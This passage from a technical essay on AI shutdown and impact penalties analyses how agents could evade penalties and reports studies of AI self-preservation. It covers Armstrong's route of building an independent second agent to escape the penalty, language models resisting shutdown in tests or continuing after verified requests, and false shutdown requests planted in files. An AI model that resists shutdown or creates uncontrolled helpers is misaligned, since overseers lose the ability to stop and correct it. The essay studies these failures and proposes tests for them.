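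The drawback is that the robot obeys even when it shouldn't. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the single-round conditions for accepting correction and still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out, Nayebi has to assume that whoever holds the switch is vigilant and cautious, so the rule depends on that person's judgement. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, altered by an attacker, will ever break such rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that regulators should rely on permissions that limit what a system can do and on external controls that don't need its cooperation.

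The rule also has to take priority over any limit on reducing people's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could assist people in the ordinary way, but only through actions that don't reduce people's long-term power below its present level. When the person in the room is about to press a permanent switch, power falls from 4 bits to 2 if the robot lets them and to 3 if it disables the switch. The limit forbids both, so a designer would have to exempt shutdown explicitly.

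The remaining choice is to let the robot refuse shutdown when people would lose a great deal. Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and that designers may need to limit users' control when requests are harmful. But somebody has to specify when the robot may refuse, and an agent that maximizes assisted reach has a reason to make those circumstances more common. The more people depend on it, the more they lose by stopping it, and the stronger its grounds for refusing. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, an organization can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system.

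In many of these cases a delay would be enough. In Carey and Everitt's ideal shutdown, the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. An agent running an electricity network could ask for confirmation once, hand over to human operators or a backup system, and then stop. This requires a time limit the agent can't extend and a backup tested in advance.

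## Testing a measure before relying on it

The calculations for the room assume that the robot optimizes its objective perfectly and that the designer's model is complete. A real agent may have learned a different objective, and the model may omit the switch, the person's reasons for pressing it or another machine. A reviewer therefore needs to see what the agent does when somebody tries to turn it off, starting with the simplest case and adding complications.

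### Six tests, in order

It helps to run each test with an errand worth 10 and again with one worth 0. If the robot resists shutdown when the errand is worth nothing, the penalty is probably the reason. A third run without the penalty shows how much resistance comes from the task alone. The reviewer should also try several weights for the penalty, since the results in the off-switch gridworlds depended on it.

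The last column of the table covers the experiments on relative reachability, attainable utility, the future-task reward and human power.

| Test | Sign of failure | Experiments so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody shuts down the robot in mid-task | It evades or delays the shutdown | Two versions of one small gridworld |
| The same, with a restart possible | It accepts only if a restart is likely | None |
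| The robot can protect or disable the switch | It disables the switch, or lets it break when a small effort would save it | Disabling only |
| The person depends on the robot | It obeys people who can manage without it and resists those who can't | None, only calculations |
| A second capable agent is present | The second agent carries on with the errand after the first has stopped | None, only calculations |
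| A long delay separates the robot's action from the shutdown | It disables the switch when the shutdown is too far off for the penalty to register | Delays of one or two steps |

In the first test, the person presses the switch halfway through the errand. The reviewer should also try a press after the errand is done because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps earning reward for a finished task has a new reason to prevent shutdown. Some requests should come from people with no authority over the robot, because a robot that stops for anyone is also unsafe.

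The second test can show whose options the robot is in effect counting. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, the errand is worth 0 and the reviewer raises the probability of a restart. If the robot counts its own reach, it will disable the switch at any probability below 1. If it counts the person's assisted reach, it will stop disabling it once the probability reaches about 1/3. If it counts what any capable actor could reach, it will have no preference about disabling the switch at any probability.

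The third test can use the loose shelf that is about to fall on the switch. A robot that ignores the switch would pass the off-switch gridworlds, which only check whether the agent disables the switch. But it would fail this test if it let the shelf fall when one step would have saved the switch.

In the fourth test, the reviewer has two people make the same request. One has a pole for working the shutter, and the other relies on the robot. A robot that treats them differently is counting the loss of its own help as damage. Heitzig and Potham's calculations predict this difference for some settings.

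In the fifth test, a second robot is in the room from the start. In a harder version, the first robot can build one.

The sixth test varies the number of steps before the press, from well within the penalty's simulated future to well beyond it. A longer simulation has its own problems. Lindner and colleagues note that the simulated agent stays idle after its current action, so an agent that considers a jump can't plan its landing, and the penalty treats the jump as a fall. A longer idle stretch will make the first step of a harmless job look like an accident more often.

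Lindner and colleagues recommend repeating tests in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where the agent will work. They compare this to testing a trading system first on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs.

### Power held by a second agent

An objection from Stuart Armstrong shows why the fifth test matters. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what one named agent can do. If that agent creates another, both measures leave out anything the new agent can do that the first can't direct.

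Suppose a locked office next door also has eight configurations, so the room and the office together have 64. The robot can't change the office, so it can reach only eight of the 64. If it copies the office key, it can reach all of them, and an absolute penalty is 56/64. If it instead builds a second robot that has a key and doesn't take orders, the first robot can still reach only eight as long as the second doesn't change the office. The penalty is then 0, although the two robots together could reach all 64. If the second robot did take orders, its abilities would count as the first robot's, and the penalty would be 56/64 again.

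The designer can't easily fix this by adding the second robot's reach to the count, because someone would first have to define what counts as an agent. Armstrong's example is a rolling boulder. Physics fixes its path just as a program fixes a simple machine's path, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could reach if it decided to turn.

Whether a penalty survives depends on what it asks of the agent. Write V(s) for the best the first agent can do at some goal from state s, and W(s) for the best the two agents could do if both worked at it. The pair can do anything the first agent can, so W(s) is at least V(s). With an inaction baseline b, in which the second agent doesn't exist, this gives

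max(V(b) − W(s), 0) ≤ max(V(b) − V(s), 0)

The left side is the pair's loss and the right side is the first agent's. A penalty meant to make the agent preserve an ability therefore still works, because an agent that keeps its own loss small also keeps the pair's loss small.

A penalty for gaining an ability no longer limits what the two agents could do, because the pair can gain a great deal of ability while the first agent gains none. It still limits what they actually do. If the second robot permanently rearranges the office, eight states drop out of the first robot's reach and eight others enter it, for a penalty of 16/64. A penalty for any change in an ability combines the penalties for gaining and losing it, so the pair's ability can rise but can't fall.

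This is a problem for shutdown because the part of an absolute penalty that discourages the robot from disabling its switch, the part that counts gains, no longer works. The part that counts losses still gives the robot a reason to stay on. A robot that has handed its errand to a second machine can let the person switch it off, as in the baseline, and incur little or no penalty while the errand continues.

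Under stepwise inaction, all three kinds of penalty fail once the second agent exists. The first agent can choose to do nothing from then on, which always has a penalty of 0, so only the steps that create the second agent can incur a penalty. Simulating a long idle stretch after those steps helps, because the comparison then closely resembles one with an inaction baseline that starts when the second agent is created.

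An agent-independent count does better here if the designer uses the inaction baseline. It counts what any actor with the robot's abilities could reach, so a broken vase scores 4/8 whichever machine broke it. This count never included the robot's own gains in power, so it can't become less accurate at measuring them.

Armstrong's argument is mathematical, with worked examples in a gridworld, and nobody seems to have trained an agent that exploits the gap. If the penalty used many reward functions, the second agent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong still expects that a capable agent could probably neutralize most of the attainable utility penalty, but not the relative reachability penalty.

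### Turner's revised penalty

Turner's answer to objections of this kind was to change what the penalty measures. In the original version, an agent could become much better at its own task without becoming any better at the auxiliary ones. Turner dropped the auxiliary reward functions and used the task reward in their place. An agent can't become better at its task without also becoming better at the same task in the penalty. The revised penalty is

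λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the maximum discounted task reward the agent could earn from a state. The state after the action is s′, and the state after doing nothing is s″. Q(s, ∅) is the value of idling for one step and then acting as well as possible, so the denominator is the value the agent would lose by idling for one step.

The penalty counts only gains, so neither shutdown nor finishing the task incurs it. The denominator also keeps the fraction from vanishing when a shutdown is far off. Disabling the switch one step sooner then makes little difference to V, but an idle step also loses little.

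With the revised penalty, the agent without a world model left its switch alone in the Correction gridworld when λ was above 0.125. With the original penalty, λ had to be above 1.

This is less of an improvement than it looks, because the revised measure also heavily penalizes ordinary progress. Suppose γ is close to 1 and an errand worth 10 is nine steps away. Each step towards it gains about as much as an idle step would lose, so the fraction is about 1. The ninth step earns the reward itself, which the penalty excludes, so the total penalty is about 8λ. If the person is about to press the switch, the robot needs one more step to disable it. The fraction for that step is also about 1, which raises the total to about 9λ.

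The robot therefore does an undisturbed errand if λ is below 1.25, and it resists shutdown if λ is below about 1.11. It does the errand and also lets people switch it off only in the narrow range between those values. The result in Correction fits this account, because a goal worth 1 with eight such steps before it would give a threshold of exactly 0.125. The agent may have been avoiding the walk to the goal more than the switch.

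The revised penalty also no longer protects the vase. Breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's ability to complete its errand, and might shorten the route. A designer who wants to prevent side effects would need a separate term for them.

It also does not fully answer Armstrong, who replied that doing nothing still incurs no penalty, so a second agent still removes all later penalties. The second agent can also carry out the task itself. Turner largely agreed, and added that an agent might try to commit itself to permanent inaction as early as possible. Turner regarded these as faults in how the formula represents inaction and expected further changes to fix them. Turner left open, as a question for experiments, whether the formula produces mild behaviour in rich environments.

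### Beyond small grids

The largest published test of attainable utility on side effects uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbours determines whether it lives at the next step. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and create or destroy adjacent cells. Its levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

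In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The reward ignored the green cells, which stood for everything else people might care about. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how those cells would have developed without the agent.

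Learning thirty random reward functions would have been far too slow in such a large world, so the researchers used one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could score on that reward. It then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

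The table compares this agent with one that had the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

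These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. The agent also lost little reward, except in the second task. A cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks where the green cells stay still if left alone. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

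The method was sensitive to its settings. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers, and the agent stopped moving at high weights. They tested the agents mainly on the eight levels used in training. In a separate experiment on the easy task, every episode had a new level, and some versions still caused far fewer side effects without losing reward.

The SafeLife experiments include no off switch and no person who might want to use one. The penalty also compares the agent's action with a single idle step, the same comparison used by the agent that disabled its switch in Correction. An agent could score perfectly on green cells and still fail the first of the six tests.

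Overman and Bayati tested their penalty for language-model agents on code editing and text games. They apply the penalty when the agent selects an action and adjust its weight after each bad outcome. Their experiments measure how often the agent does something harmful. They don't use the penalty in training, so the experiments can't show what an agent would learn from it.

### Does training on such a penalty teach an aversion to shutdown?

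An agent trained with an agent-centric penalty might learn to avoid shutdown and continue to do so even after the designer removes the penalty. This depends on what goal the agent learns in training, which may differ from the reward function the designer wrote.

The closest theoretical argument is in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

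Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on, and no state it can reach from there occurred in training. Like the power-seeking theorem, the proof swaps rewards between states, in this case between shutdown and some state the agent can return to repeatedly. The agent can then collect the higher reward many times, so carrying on is best if γ is high enough. The new goal fits the training just as well as the old one, because the swap affects only states the agent never saw.

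If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If the room were entirely new to the robot and γ were 0.9, the share would again be at least 8/9.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on relaxing them:

- The agent learns a goal, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely.
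- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The new situation leads to no state that occurred in training.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the first assumption, much as Thorstad objected to counting reshuffled rewards. It adds that modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. This seems right about language models, and it makes the 8/9 figure a poor forecast of how often they will resist shutdown.

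The theorem also can't show whether a penalty makes matters worse. Under its assumptions, training places no constraint on rewards in the new situation, so the bound is the same whether or not the designer used a penalty. A penalty could make a difference only if agents do generalize from training, as Thorstad says.

In that case, a robot that is never switched off in training could plausibly learn "keep my own options open" instead of "leave things unbroken". The two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour while the robot is running, much as "get the coin" and "get to the end" did, but they lead to different behaviour when someone tries to switch it off. An agent-independent penalty should make the robot less likely to learn the first goal, but this is a guess about how training generalizes, and only an experiment could settle it.

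Recent tests show that some language models resist shutdown, but not why they do. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that continuing would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, which suggests that much of it came from confusion about which instruction took priority.

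In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first test on a large scale. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of 150 coding tasks and sessions and tested how seven models responded in 63,000 trials. The models could check whether a request came from an authorized operator. Depending on the set of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, and the highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still carried on, often citing unfinished work.

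Without the check, the worst figure rose to 47.5%. The researchers also planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones. Biyani and colleagues note that their method doesn't test whether a model would try to prevent a request, so it covers little of the third test. It also covers only goals given in the model's instructions, not goals the model may have acquired in training.

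*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It also warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test doesn't show that the model has a goal of self-preservation.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. The researchers chose 64 of the resulting datasets for a study with human experts, eight for each of eight behaviours. Only eight were meant to increase resistance to shutdown, but 67% of the 64 did. The researchers think this is because the training made models more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, where the original model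 often gave a disclaimer or a stock refusal. The datasets came from a search for side effects, so the figure doesn't apply to training data in general. But it shows that a rise in measured resistance after training may have nothing to do with the objective.

None of these studies compares models trained with and without an option-preserving or reversibility objective, and no other published experiment appears to either. To make that comparison, researchers would train copies of an agent on the same tasks, with no off switch present: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on its own lost options, and one with an agent-independent penalty. They would then remove the penalties and put each copy through the six tests. Ye and colleagues' result is a reason to include the copy without a penalty, since extra training alone might change how an agent responds to shutdown.
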